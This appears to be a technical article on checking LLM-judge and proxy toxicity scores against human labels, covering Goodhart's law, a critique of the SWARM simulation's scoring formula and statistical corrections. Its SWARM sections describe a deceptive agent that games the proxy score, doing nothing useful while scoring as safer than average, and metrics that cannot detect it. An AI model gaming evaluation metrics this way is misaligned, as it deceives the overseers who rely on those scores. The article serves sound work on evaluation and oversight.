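# Checking automated toxicity and quality scores against independent evidence

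## What a judge score estimates and what an anchor adds

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model, the judge, rates the outputs of another AI system, for instance for toxicity, helpfulness or correctness. The judge may be prompted or specially trained for the job. Developers use this method because human raters are slow and expensive, and a chat agent produces far more text than any team can read. Some evaluators instead use a formula to compute a score from usage signals, such as finished tasks or rejected answers. Both kinds of score are estimates, because logs don't record how toxic or how good the outputs really are. The evaluator therefore has to check either score against other evidence.

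This section uses one invented example throughout. An evaluator has 10,000 replies from a customer-service chat agent and wants to know how many are toxic and how many are helpful. A reply's true value, v, is whether it really has the property being measured. The judge reads all 10,000 replies and flags 5 percent as toxic. A formula based on user complaints and broken-off conversations gives an estimate of 4 percent; such an estimate is called a proxy score, written v̂. The evaluator then draws 200 replies at random and has people label them. Their verdicts are the anchor, which is a measurement used to check a score and whose errors do not come from the scorer. The 200 replies, which have both a score and an anchor verdict, are the labelled sample.

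Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the symbols v and v̂ in this sense for simulated groups of AI agents, where v̂ is a weighted sum of observable signals. They list the lack of calibration against human labels as a limitation of their work. The idea of a true value also needs care, because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about the right label for some replies. Toxicity and helpfulness are abstract and contested concepts, which is why *Position* (2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face.

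Suppose people mark 18 of the 200 replies as toxic (9 percent), while the judge marks 10 (5 percent). Nine of the judge's 10 are among the people's 18, and the other is a false alarm. The judge's sensitivity, the share of toxic replies it catches, is 9 out of 18, or 50 percent. Its specificity, the share of harmless replies it does not mark as toxic, is 181 out of 182, and its false-positive rate is 1 in 182. The judge–truth gap is the average judge score minus the average anchor verdict on the same replies, here 5 − 9 = −4 percentage points. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call the same kind of difference estimation bias; a negative value means that the judge understates how common toxic output is. An inaccurate judge can still have a gap of zero, for example if it makes nine misses and nine false alarms.

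Using only the 200 human labels would give an imprecise estimate. A share of 9 percent in a random sample of that size is compatible with anything from about 5 to 13 percent among all 10,000 replies. The judge's 5 percent has a sampling error of less than half a point, but it is biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general statistical problem as combining a small set that gives a noisy estimate on its own with a large set that gives a biased one.

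### Three gaps that look alike

When an evaluator reports that a proxy score "agrees well", it matters what it agrees with. The total error of v̂ splits into three parts:

v̂ − v = (v̂ − judge) + (judge − anchor) + (anchor − v)

The equation holds for any four quantities on the same scale, because the judge and the anchor each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. In the example, the formula gives 4 percent on the labelled sample, the judge gives 5 and the people give 9. If the truth, which nobody in the example knows, is 10 percent, the equation becomes −6 = (−1) + (−4) + (−1).

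The evaluator can easily compute the gap between formula and judge on all 10,000 replies, but can measure the gap between judge and anchor only on the 200 labelled ones, and cannot directly measure the gap between anchor and truth. The comparison between the two automated scores is therefore the easiest to run, but here it reveals only one point of a six-point error.

The formula and the judge agree because they fail on the same replies. Suppose that of the 20 toxic replies in the sample, ten are open insults and ten are veiled ones, politely worded but contemptuous. Users complain about the open insults and the judge flags them, but few users complain about the veiled ones and the judge misses those too. Agreement between the formula and the judge is then evidence only about open insults.

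Shared errors of this kind are common among real judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, on material from seven benchmarks with human labels. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96.0 percent of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. On all seven of their data sets with graded criteria, the automated judges also agreed more with one another than with the human labels, although noise in the labels could explain this difference by itself.

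Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

and with φ = 0.391 the nine judges come to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right in practically every such case. The task was not toxicity, and the figure for φ may differ there, but the formula applies to any panel whose members' errors correlate about equally.

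A large gap between two scores shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. If the formula gave 4 percent and the judge 12, the truth could be either of these or some other value. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) reports such a gap for program code that a tool had reconstructed from machine code and a language model had then tidied up. On a scale from 1 to 5, an LLM judge rated the usefulness of the raw code 1.30 and of the tidied code 4.75. A human rater gave the same code 3.00 and 4.25. The improvement was therefore 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores, and most of the disagreement concerned the raw code. Asjad is right not to call this a judge error, because the human scores came from one volunteer without experience in the field, who rated 20 pairs.

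### Order, difference and level

Asjad's judge and the human rater mostly agreed on which code was better (their rank correlation was 0.77) and disagreed on how much better. These are separate achievements, and a score can manage one without the other. Suppose that the evaluator compares four versions of the chat agent by the percentage of replies that count as helpful, according to people and according to two different judges:

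| Version | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 84 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 86 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 88 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 90 |

Rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and its highest value is 1. Both judges have a rank correlation of 1 with the human scores. Judge A's scores are all 30 points too low, but the differences between them are correct. Judge B's scores have a spread of 6 points, compared with 30 for the human scores, and are 22 points too high on average.

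Whether this matters depends on the decision. Either judge is good enough for choosing the best version. An evaluator deciding whether version 4 justifies a higher price than version 1 needs to know the size of the difference, and Judge B would make the upgrade look pointless. If company policy requires at least 75 percent of replies to be helpful, the evaluator needs the score itself to be accurate. People would pass only version 4, while Judge A would pass none of the versions and Judge B would pass all of them.

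Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give a short proof that no amount of correct ordering fixes the level. Take any scores x for the responses to one task, with average x̄, and replace each by ax + b, where a is positive. The order stays the same. Now pick any average m you like and set b = m − ax̄; the new scores have exactly that average. Since a and b can differ from task to task, a judge can order the responses within every task perfectly and still get every task average wrong, and with it the comparison between tasks. (A scale with fixed end points limits how far the averages can move, but does not remove the problem.)

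In their data, workers with experience in an occupation rated AI responses to tasks from that occupation on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means usable without edits. Of 33 judge set-ups, 25 scored at least 60 percent on a measure of agreement with the workers about which of two responses was better. Yet the judges' estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent, compared with 61.1 percent according to the workers. The judge whose average score was closest to the workers', off by only 0.12 points, still overstated the acceptable share by 17 percentage points because its scores bunched together near the threshold.

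*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that human and judge scores often rank items in the same order but differ in absolute value. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measures this difference for toxicity in two ways, using human ratings on a 1–7 scale as the reference. It calculates bias, in which scores that are too high offset scores that are too low, and mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors regardless of direction.

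A constant error in a judge's scores cancels out when two systems are compared, but the error may differ between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. The judge therefore overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially models from the same provider, and understates the accuracy of stronger ones. The paper advises calibrating every pairing of model and judge on ground truth. Calibration here means adjusting scores until they match the average true value of the outputs that receive them. Transport is the separate question of whether an adjustment learned on one system stays correct for another.

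### What can serve as an anchor

Human labels are the usual anchor. People can apply the concept the evaluator cares about, and can recognize veiled insults that a judge misses. However, human labels are expensive, and labellers do not always agree with one another.

An exact check is a program that decides whether an output passes, such as a test suite for code or a comparison with a known answer. It gives the same result every time and involves no opinion. But it covers only what someone can write down as a rule, and nobody has such a rule for condescension. The program also needs checking. In Asjad's first test run, the tidied code failed about twenty percentage points more often than the raw code. The gap came from bugs in the test program, which could not handle the new names and comments that the model had been told to add. After the repairs, 75 of 125 tidied programs passed, compared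 with 77 raw ones.

A stronger model can label all 10,000 replies overnight, but its errors overlap with the judge's. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their comparison with each vendor's more expensive model and found that these models made the same mistakes. A stronger model is an anchor only to the extent that its errors differ from the judge's, and finding that out still requires human labels or an exact check.

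Later outcomes are events that the score ought to predict, such as a purchase, a return visit, or a complaint a month later. They do not depend on any rater's opinion of the text, but they arrive late and are influenced by many things besides the reply. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) tested whether the separate quality scores in a judge's rubric were associated with sales, and found no association for the score for remembering the context of a conversation. The paper attributes this to the rubric. The judge may have measured contextual memory correctly, but contextual memory did not matter for sales. Human labels made with the same rubric would not have revealed the problem. Medicine has a similar difficulty with surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory values that can improve while patients get worse.

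### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has assumed that the replies stay fixed while the evaluator scores them. Usually people also want to improve the agent, and the score is the obvious target. Optimisation pressure is any process that selects or trains outputs for a high score. Examples range from generating several replies and keeping the best-scoring one to reinforcement learning, which uses the score as a reward during training.

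In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. His remark is popularly paraphrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score that tracked quality may likewise stop tracking it once someone tries to raise the score.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this happens. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between the score and the quality it is meant to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates are not the best players. If a helpfulness score is the sum of true helpfulness and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance, then a reply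 that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points more helpful than average, and the other 2 points are error. Selecting replies by score still improves helpfulness, but by less than the gain in score, and the evaluator can correct for the difference.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a range where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds. It is harder to foresee because a labelled sample of 200 ordinary replies contains few or no replies of the extreme kind that heavy optimisation produces.

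In causal Goodhart, the score depends on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model learns to reward length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, the system being evaluated manipulates the score. The same paper describes its own models as too weak to do this and warns against extending its results to more capable ones.

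*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If these errors are not rare enough, a search for the highest score increasingly finds them.

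Training the chat agent to lower the judge's toxicity score makes an earlier check of the judge unreliable. Before training, 10 percent of the agent's replies were toxic, half of them openly, and the judge's estimate was 5 percent. Training removes nine out of ten open insults, but veiled ones replace them, so the judge's estimate falls to 1 percent while the true share stays at 10. An evaluator who adds the old five-point gap to the new estimate gets 6 percent, which is still too low, and can only discover the error by labelling a new sample of replies from the trained agent.

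## Simulation: a proxy score with no anchor

After retraining a chat agent, an evaluator can sample another 200 replies and have people label them. This isn't possible in a simulation with scripted agents, because the interactions are only numbers and there is no text for people to read. The results therefore depend on the formula that turns those numbers into a score.

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems), which Aiersilan and Savitt described in April 2026, is a simulation of this kind. It models populations of AI agents that propose interactions to one another and accept or reject them. Researchers use it to test rules meant to keep these populations safe, such as transaction taxes, random audits, or a "circuit breaker" that freezes agents whose recent toxicity is too high. The main experiments cover seven scenarios, each run five times with different random numbers.

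### From four signals to a toxicity rate

For each interaction, SWARM records progress on the task, the amount of rework, the number of rejections by a verifier (a component that checks the work) and the engagement that the agent generates. It combines them into the proxy score with these default weights:

v̂ = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework signal + 0.2 × rejection signal + 0.2 × engagement

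The score runs from −1 to +1. The calculations below assume that each signal has the same range, and that an interaction with no rework or rejections gets +1 on both the rework and rejection signals.

A second formula turns the score into a "soft label", p, which is meant to be the probability that the interaction is beneficial:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·v̂))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gives p = 0.5 at v̂ = 0. A larger k makes the curve steeper, and Aiersilan and Savitt set k at 2. An interaction with v̂ = 0.5 therefore gets p = 0.73, whereas a pass/fail label would record only a pass.

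The toxicity rate is the mean of 1 − p over accepted interactions. It estimates the share of accepted interactions that are not beneficial, and does not measure insulting language. The quality gap is the mean p of accepted interactions minus the mean p of rejected ones. Suppose the agents accept three interactions with p of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and reject two with 0.5 and 0.3. Toxicity is then 0.30, and the quality gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A negative gap would mean that the agents tend to accept the worse interactions.

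### How much depends on k

Because v̂ always lies between −1 and +1, p at k = 2 always lies between 0.119 and 0.881. The toxicity rate would therefore be at least 0.119 even if every interaction in a population were beneficial, and at most 0.881 even if every interaction were harmful.

The choice of k also affects everything in between. In the baseline scenario, toxicity is 0.30, which corresponds to a v̂ of about 0.42 if all accepted interactions are alike. In the table, v̂ stays at that value and only k changes. The last two columns use the baseline payoffs, in which a beneficial interaction creates a surplus of 2 for the two parties, while a harmful one creates a loss of 1 for them and 2 units of harm to others.

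| k | Lowest possible toxicity | Toxicity at v̂ ≈ 0.42 | Surplus per interaction | Surplus after both parties pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.5 | +0.9 |

The SWARM project's website, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, describes toxicity above 0.3 as "serious problems". The baseline's toxicity is exactly 0.3 at k = 2 and far lower at k = 4, although the agents behave identically in both cases. Such a threshold is meaningful only if k is correct, and Aiersilan and Savitt did not estimate k from data.

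The last column bears on one of their main findings. They varied the share of expected harm charged to the agents, from nothing to the full amount for each party. Total welfare fell from 262 to −68 while toxicity stayed at 0.315, and they concluded that charging the full amount makes the population unsustainable at this level of harm. The six welfare figures lie on a straight line to within rounding because the scripted agents don't react to the charge and the program just subtracts a larger multiple of the same sum. The point where the line crosses zero depends on p, and therefore on k. If k were 4 and the agents accepted the same interactions, welfare would stay positive even at the full charge.

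Changing k can change how scenarios compare on average toxicity, even though any positive k leaves individual interactions in the same order. Suppose that under rule X every accepted interaction has v̂ = 0.4, while under rule Y half have 1.0 and half 0.05. At k = 2, average toxicity is 0.31 under X and 0.30 under Y. At k = 4, it is 0.17 under X and 0.23 under Y. This matters for the paper's best-known comparison, in which strict governance gave the same toxicity as no governance (0.300 in both) and 40 percent less welfare. The tie might well hold at a different k, but only if the two scenarios produce similar spreads of v̂ as well as similar averages.

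Some of the averages that the paper reports for p also can't have come from its published formula. To test how sensitive p is to the weights, Aiersilan and Savitt report its average for honest agents and for adversarial ones, which try to do as much harm as possible. The adversarial average is 0.150 with equal weights, 0.098 with the default weights and 0.034 when task progress gets a weight of 0.8. The last two are below 0.119, the minimum that the formula allows. Even with every signal at its worst, an average of 0.034 would require a k of at least about 3.35, and the paper gives no value other than 2. The honest average with the task-heavy weights, 0.865, is too high. Honest agents typically make task progress of 0.8, so their v̂ should average no more than 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.84, which gives a p of 0.84 at most. Perhaps these runs used a steeper curve. Honest agents may still rank above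 adversarial ones under all three sets of weights, as Aiersilan and Savitt conclude.

### An agent that does nothing and scores well

One of SWARM's agent types is deceptive. It generates high engagement and keeps rework artificially low while making almost no progress on the task. Take the extreme case, with no progress, no rework, no rejections and full engagement:

v̂ = 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

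p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) ≈ 0.77

Its contribution to toxicity is 0.23, against an average of 0.30 in the baseline run. An agent that delivers nothing therefore looks safer than average, and a population of only such agents would comfortably pass the website's test. Welfare is also wrong, because the payoff formula assigns each of these interactions an expected surplus of about 1.3.

Another agent completes most of the task (progress of 0.8) and satisfies the verifier, but it needs some rework and attracts only average engagement, so its rework and engagement signals are both 0. Its v̂ is 0.32 + 0.2 = 0.52 and its p is 0.74, so the formula ranks it below the agent that did nothing.

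How well the deceptive agent does depends heavily on the verifier. If the verifier rejected its work so often that the rejection signal fell to −1, v̂ would drop to 0.2 and p to 0.60. The weights also affect p, which is 0.82 with equal weights and 0.60 with the task-heavy weights. The published sensitivity test compares only honest and adversarial agents, which differ on nearly every signal and are easy to tell apart under any sensible weighting. It omits the deceptive agent, which is the harder case because it does well on three of the four signals.

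This is adversarial Goodhart, which the simulation includes by design. A newer version of SWARM adds a second source of optimisation pressure, an experimental loop that automatically changes the governance settings and evaluates each scenario against an objective. If the objective were low toxicity, the loop could select settings under which deceptive agents crowd out ordinary ones, because those settings produce a lower toxicity score (0.23 versus 0.30).

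### The self-optimising agent

Aiersilan and Savitt's best evidence for soft labels comes from a companion experiment with an agent that makes itself cheaper to run. Over 20 epochs (rounds of the simulation) and 579 interactions, the agent cut its costs by 98 percent, going through phases they call farming, drifting and degraded. Its quality declined, but it kept passing the pass/fail tests, which measured its acceptance rate and benchmark pass rate. The decline showed up in the soft metrics, including the trend in toxicity, the quality gap and the variance of quality.

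Suppose that an interaction passes if p is above 0.5, and that an agent's p falls from 0.80 to 0.55. Its pass rate stays at 100 percent, while its toxicity rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The pass rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so a slow decline doesn't show until scores cross it. Continuous scores have the advantage of showing the decline earlier, and a language-model judge that gave marks out of ten would have the same advantage.

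This is an advantage over thresholds, but it is little evidence that p is accurate. In this experiment the decline showed up in the signals. If the agent had saved its 98 percent by dropping the task while keeping engagement high, as the deceptive agent does, its p could have settled at 0.77. Aiersilan and Savitt write that each soft metric detected the decline "independently", but all of them are computed from the same p, so if p is wrong, they are probably all wrong.

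### Why v̂ cannot vouch for itself

Suppose a random number generator replaces v̂, so that p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agents accept every interaction with p above 0.5. The mean p is 0.75 for accepted interactions and 0.25 for rejected ones, so the quality gap is 0.5 and toxicity is 0.25. By these metrics, the population appears to choose its interactions very well, although p contains no information about them. When acceptance depends on p, a positive quality gap shows only that the agents applied their acceptance rule.

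The SWARM package page describes another metric, the "illusion delta", as the gap between how good a system looks and how consistent it is. It is the mean p of accepted interactions minus the consistency of decisions when the program replays them. This can expose an agent that behaves well in one run and badly in the next. But if the deceptive agent behaves identically in every replay, its consistency is 1 and its illusion delta is 0.77 − 1 = −0.23, and a low value indicates a "genuinely stable system" according to the package page. The replays test whether the result is repeatable, so they cannot detect an error that recurs every time.

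Aiersilan and Savitt also ran the framework with agents based on language models. In one experiment, agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a mean p of 0.752 and payoffs close to those of the scripted agents (0.544 and 0.551). Aiersilan and Savitt take this as a sign that the evaluation works consistently on text from language models. The formula can process such interactions and gives similar numbers, but this doesn't show that the interactions were similarly good, because the payoffs are calculated from p.

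A second experiment accidentally comes closer to testing the score. Agents based on Claude models with explicit safety instructions received slightly higher toxicity scores than the others. Aiersilan and Savitt attribute this to the agents' cautious language, which the scoring rule counted as less cooperative. If so, the score penalised a manner of speaking. The explanation is plausible, but the difference was marginal, and none of the experiment's 19 statistical comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out whether the cautious agents behaved any worse.

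The same difficulty arises with what the project calls the "purity paradox". SWARM's website reports that populations with only 20 percent honest agents reach 55 percent higher welfare than entirely honest ones. It describes this as a measurement artefact that disappears once agents bear at least half of the harm they cause. That explanation is sensible, and the project deserves credit for printing it beside the result. However, the result drew suspicion because it was surprising, and an artefact that matched expectations would probably have attracted less attention.

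The obvious next step would be to compare v̂ with another score, even an imperfect one. No comparison of v̂ with a language-model judge or human labels appears on the project's website, its package page or the front page of its code repository. The package page for SWARM calls the curve that produces p a "calibrated sigmoid", but in the paper Aiersilan and Savitt more accurately call it "a stark simplification" that still needs calibration against human labels.

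### An anchor study for v̂

The missing study needs interactions that a person can read, so it has to start with agents based on language models, which leave a transcript and perhaps a finished piece of work. The evaluator first has to define "beneficial". SWARM treats the true value as either +1 or −1, so labellers will ask how to label an interaction in which a deceptive agent wastes everyone's time but does no further damage. If "not beneficial" and "harmful" are meant to be the same, the evaluator should state that in the instructions.

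The sample should cover the whole range of v̂, because a random draw would contain mostly interactions near the average, which would help little in estimating the slope of the curve. The evaluator could divide v̂ into five bands, separate accepted from rejected interactions within each band, and draw 24 from each of the ten groups, 240 in all. Rejected interactions belong in the sample because the quality gap depends on them. Including them also lets the evaluator test whether the agents detect something that the four signals miss, in which case accepted interactions would turn out better than rejected ones with the same v̂.

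*SafeClawBench* (2026), a security benchmark for tool-using AI agents, has a sampling plan of about this size. It selects 240 responses, 40 for each family of attacks, balances passes and failures where possible, and favours cases on which its different measures of harm disagree. The labellers record whether the attack succeeded, whether the evidence supports actual harm, and whether the case is ambiguous. Favouring disagreements is a good way to find errors, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. An evaluator who did this for v̂ would have to weight each group by its real frequency before estimating the toxicity of a population.

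At least two people should label each interaction without seeing v̂, p, the agent's type or whether the other agent accepted. Labellers who knew that an agent had a p of 0.77 might judge it more leniently, and their errors would then no longer be independent of the score. *Judge Calibration* describes how the annotation tool Potato handles this for language-model judges. People label a sample without seeing the models' answers, and the program then reports accuracy, agreement and calibration. The same procedure would work for a formula.

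The evaluator can now fit a curve to the labels:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·v̂

SWARM's formula is the special case in which the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 2. The intercept needs as much attention as the slope, because a = 0 assumes that an interaction with v̂ = 0 is as likely to be beneficial as not. Suppose the labellers find 30 percent of interactions beneficial at v̂ = 0 and 50 percent at v̂ = 0.6. Then a = −0.85 and b = 1.41. An interaction with the baseline's v̂ of 0.42 has a 44 percent chance of being beneficial, and the toxicity rate is 0.56 instead of 0.30. Plotting the share of beneficial interactions in each band, without a curve, is also useful. If the share is lower in the top band than in the one below, perhaps because deceptive agents are concentrated there, no choice of a and b will fit.

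If the true slope is 2, 240 labels spread evenly over the range would determine it to within about 0.6, which is precise enough to distinguish a k of 2 from a k of 4. Researchers can then use the statistical estimators developed for language-model judges to apply the result to thousands of unlabelled interactions with a valid margin of error.

The evaluator then has to repeat the fit for each type of agent, because a curve that is right for the whole population can be wrong for every type in it. Suppose 80 percent of the interactions at v̂ = 0.6 come from honest agents and 20 percent from deceptive ones. If 96 percent of the honest agents' interactions are beneficial and none of the deceptive agents' are, then 77 percent are beneficial overall, which matches the prediction of SWARM's formula. The pooled check shows no error, even though p is 19 points too low for the honest agents and 77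 points too high for the deceptive ones. If the deceptive agents' share then doubles to 40 percent, only 58 percent of these interactions are beneficial, but p is still 0.77.

Forty labels per type would leave the slope uncertain by about 1.4 either way, which is too imprecise to be useful. The slope hardly matters for the deceptive agent, because its scores cluster around one value, and forty labels there are enough to tell a true rate of 77 percent from one near zero. The SWARM package page describes a deceptive agent that first builds trust through honest behaviour and then exploits it. Labels from that agent's early interactions would make v̂ look accurate, so the evaluator needs to sample late interactions as well.

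## Statistical theory: correcting a judge with a small labelled sample

An evaluator can use a small labelled sample to estimate a judge's errors and correct its average score over thousands of unlabelled outputs. The two main methods are the Rogan–Gladen correction, which estimates the judge's error rates and uses them to calculate the true rate from the judge's observed rate, and prediction-powered inference, which measures the average difference between the judge's scores and the labels on the sample, then subtracts it from the judge's average.

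In this section's example, the judge flags 18 percent of a chat agent's 10,000 replies as toxic. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The true share of toxic replies is 10 percent, but the evaluator doesn't know that. People label another 200 replies, drawn at random from the same traffic.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published their correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. A judge's flags likewise come from two sources:

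observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the example this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of the flags are false alarms, because harmless replies are nine times as common as toxic ones. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.8 = 10 percent

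The denominator is the judge's discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's J. If J is zero, the judge flags toxic and harmless replies at the same rate and the formula has no solution. The formula can also give a negative rate. This judge would flag 10 percent of replies even if none were toxic, so an observed rate of 8 percent would give a corrected rate of −2.5 percent, which the evaluator would report as zero.

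Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that the raw rate is too high when the property is rare and too low when it is common. The bias changes direction at a true rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 50 percent in the example. The same judge can therefore overstate the toxicity of one system and understate that of another.

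In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the 200 labels, and when the property is rare, errors in specificity change the corrected rate far more. If the estimated specificity is 0.92 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate rises from 10 to 12.2 percent. Overestimating sensitivity by the same amount would lower it only to 9.8 percent.

### An interval that counts both samples

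The confidence interval of Lee and colleagues includes the uncertainty from both sets of replies. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where θ is the corrected rate, p is the judge's observed rate on n unlabelled replies, q₁ is sensitivity and q₀ is specificity. People marked m₁ of the labelled replies as toxic and m₀ as harmless. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance to either side. Because the approximation is poor for small samples, Lee and colleagues first add one imaginary success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two of each to the observed rate. They also shift the centre slightly.

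If the 200 labels are for 20 toxic and 180 harmless replies, and the judge is right on 90 percent of each, the interval runs from 4.3 to 15.7 percent. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 86 percent of the variance, uncertainty about sensitivity for 11 percent and sampling of the 10,000 unlabelled replies for 3 percent, so running the judge on another million replies would hardly narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled items, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Their interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, whereas an interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out.

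They also propose a rule for dividing the labels between the two kinds of reply:

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m₁, where κ = (1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)

The evaluator first labels a pilot set, for instance ten replies of each kind, to estimate κ. In the example κ is 1, so the rule gives 36 toxic and 164 harmless replies. The standard error of the corrected rate is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for an equal split. A random draw has a slightly lower standard error, 2.7 points, because the rule assumes a nearly perfect judge and so uses the observed rate of 18 percent instead of the true rate of 10 percent.

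The rule is most useful when the evaluator already has a set of replies whose true labels are known. If the evaluator has no such set and looks for toxic replies only among those the judge flagged, the estimate of sensitivity will be invalid, because the sample will leave out the toxic replies that the judge missed.

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also just report their average and ignore the judge. Its standard error is 2.1 points in the example, so the Rogan–Gladen correction makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the judge's verdicts are unlimited, the correction beats the same number of human labels only if the true rate lies within

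½ ± √( ½ − 1 / (4(2q − 1)²) )

For q = 0.9 this range is 17 to 83 percent, and below a q of about 0.85 there is no such range. Lee and colleagues estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two AI responses is better, and none was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

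Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced under that name in 2023, does not need sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

If people mark 20 of the 200 labelled replies as toxic (10 percent) and the judge marks 36 (18 percent), the estimate is 18 + (10 − 18) = 10 percent. The term in parentheses is the judge–truth gap with its sign reversed. The method also works for graded scores, such as helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 7. However bad the judge is, the estimate is right on average, provided the labelled outputs are a random sample from the population the evaluator wants to measure.

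A PPI estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. PPI replaces the sampling error of the human labels with that of the differences between human and judge, which improves precision only if the differences vary less than the labels do. In the example the differences vary slightly more (a variance of 0.094 compared with 0.090), so using the judge's 10,000 verdicts raises the standard error from 2.1 to 2.2 points.

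Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a tuning weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and λ = 1 is plain PPI. The term in brackets checks whether the sample is typical. Suppose the judge flags 22 percent of the labelled replies but 18 percent of the others. The sample then probably contains too many toxic replies, so the estimate should come down, and λ determines by how much.

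The best weight depends on what a flag is worth. In the example, 50 percent of flagged replies are toxic, as are 1.2 percent of unflagged ones. Each extra flag therefore corresponds to about 0.49 extra toxic replies, and 4 points too many flags mean about 2 points too much toxicity. For n labelled and N unlabelled outputs the exact formula is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [ (1 + n/N) × Var(judge) ]

which gives 0.48. The evaluator estimates it from the labelled sample. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the human ones, λ comes out near zero and the method falls back on the human labels.

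*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) applied the same correction to the automatic metrics of that time, before it had its current name, using the term control variates.

### Which correction is more precise

Rogan–Gladen also fits the PPI++ formula, with a weight λ of 1/J, or 1.25 in the example, where J is 0.8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives this for labels reused from another system, and the algebra is the same for labels from the system itself. The methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the labelled sample looks unusual.

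Two unlucky samples, both drawn from replies with a true toxicity rate of 10 percent, show why that matters. In sample A, people find 30 toxic replies instead of the expected 20, and the judge, erring at its usual rates, flags 44. In sample B, people find the expected 20, but the judge raises 27 false alarms instead of the expected 18 and flags 45.

| Method | λ | Estimate from sample A (%) | Estimate from sample B (%) | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
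|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.48 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 324 |
| PPI | 1 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 186 |
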